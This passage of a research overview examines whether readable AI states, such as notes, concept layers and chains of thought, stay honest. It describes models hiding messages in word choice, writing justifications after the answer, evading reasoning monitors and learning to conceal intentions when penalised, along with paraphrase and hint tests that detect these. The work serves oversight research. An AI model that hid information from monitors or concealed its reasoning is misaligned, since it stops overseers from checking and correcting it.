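The scheme needs new concepts to arrive in small pieces that people can understand, but a new mode of prediction may not arrive that way. In the Game of Life, specifying the position of a single glider on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid takes about 20 bits. An AI with eight free bits could pass on only fragments of its list of gliders, and those fragments might be meaningless on their own. Researchers might also have to explain new concepts faster than they can study them. Even if the notes were honest, an AI that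 had to continue from them might lose so much detail that it became far less capable. Its honesty while working from notes would then be weak evidence of how it behaves without them.

*Note-Taking without Hidden Messages* proposes a way to remove codes that survive the rewriting. Two AIs learn the meaning of ordinary words from similar data, so they should use those words in the same way, but each should invent its own code. The developer trains each AI to write only notes that both the other AI and an earlier version of itself would have been likely to write. The training also penalizes longer notes, so private codes should disappear. Requiring agreement with the earlier version is meant to slow the invention of a shared code. According to the proposal, the mechanisms for hiding information might remain in the network, so the codes could return soon after this training stopped.

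### A test with pictures of birds

Image classifiers can be used to measure both how much a readable layer reduces performance and how much hidden information it carries. A concept bottleneck model for birds first estimates whether features that people have names for, such as spotted wings, are present, then identifies the species from those estimates alone. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* tested such models on more than 10,000 photographs of 200 species, using 109 features.

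The experiment compared three kinds of training. In independent training, the second half learns to name birds from people's labels for the features. In sequential training, it learns from the first half's finished estimates. In joint training, both halves learn together, so the first half can adjust its estimates to help the second. The experiment also replaced the estimates with people's labels to see whether the second half was using the features as people do.

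| Training | Birds named correctly from the model's estimates | Birds named correctly from people's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | – | about 50% |
| Sequential | about 40% | 30% |
| Joint | about 70% | 15% |

Joint training gained 30 percentage points by sending extra information through the readable layer. Replacing the model's estimates with people's labels removed that information, and the jointly trained model then did worst. Its features still had human names, but the second half of the model was using information that those names didn't describe.

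Comparing two AIs did badly in this test. Two jointly trained models that started from the same pre-trained network hid the information in such similar ways that one could read the other's estimates almost as well as its own. Training them to agree would therefore have preserved much of the hidden code. Models that started from scratch did not share a code, but they were far less accurate. Predictors in a chain usually have a common origin, particularly if they are checkpoints of one network, so they would probably share a code, as the first pair did.

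Two other results are useful to a developer looking for such codes. The networks put most of the extra information in features that are rarely present, where small changes to the estimate barely affect its ordinary meaning. Although different models' codes were similar, a small network could identify which of two models had produced a set of estimates with 82% to 98% accuracy, so hidden information leaves detectable traces.

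Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe such leakage as a known weakness of concept bottleneck models. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain that the usual training doesn't prevent it, because a value that can be used to predict a concept may also contain other information.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) combines readability with compression. Its training method penalises the information that the concepts carry about the image, while preserving the information they carry about the right answer. This should remove irrelevant detail. But a hidden message that helps to name the bird also carries information about the right answer, so the penalty alone does not clearly favour removing it.

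### Reasoning that models write in words

Language models already produce something like a readable internal state. Before answering a hard question, they work through it in text called a chain of thought. A reporter for a series of such models could read this text, whose format would change much less from one model to the next than the models' activations.

Researchers measure several properties of this text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility, which is how well a person can follow the reasoning without help, and coverage, which is whether the text includes all the reasoning needed for the final answer. Reasoning in the wrong language can score zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker model can successfully continue a stronger model's reasoning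 when given part of it. A developer could use this test to check whether M_k can still follow M_(k+1). None of these scores establishes that the text is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which readable reasoning can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

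- A model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Testers can plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it.
- A model may need the extra computation that writing provides, while the words themselves mean little. Testers can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
- A model may hide a message in its choice of words. Testers can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model then does worse.

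The paraphrasing test does in an experiment what the rewriting model was supposed to do for the note-taking AI throughout training.

The strongest models have become harder to monitor in this way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitors were substantially less able to use the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than that of earlier models. Astra could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it was much better than its predecessors at controlling what its reasoning revealed. As Davies and Bearman report, other developers found smaller changes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over what its reasoning revealed than an earlier Mythos model. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and found no increase in control after accounting for the length of the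 reasoning. The trend in faithfulness is mixed. Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Anthropic's audits still found unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that Astra's reasoning contains messages concealed in ordinary text, the kind of hidden code that ARC worried about. It says the risk of evasion may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Most of its evidence of evasion came from tests in which the model was told to avoid detection, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

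The more serious problem for a chain is probably that models can do a growing number of tasks without written reasoning. The text can stay readable and truthful while covering less of what the model works out. A reporter that reads only the text would then be honest but incomplete, like one that answers from an earlier predictor. The change could also be gradual, with no link where the text suddenly stops making sense.

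Training can also damage the text. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions without changing what it does. So in any scheme where overseers approve the readable state, rewarding notes that look right to them may turn the writer of the notes into a human simulator. Training the notes only on how much they help the forecasts would be safer, but that kind of training taught the bird classifiers to hide information.

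Developers also have a commercial reason to drop the text. Writing out every thought slows a model down, and some research models have reasoned entirely in their internal states. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading model that works this way, although press reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning internally before it writes anything. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of each model's design, so they can check whether the model still needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. A developer of a chain would need the same check at every link. The developer could also choose a design that can't reason at length without writing, but it would then be competing with models that can. OpenAI released Astra while acknowledging that its reasoning had become harder to monitor.
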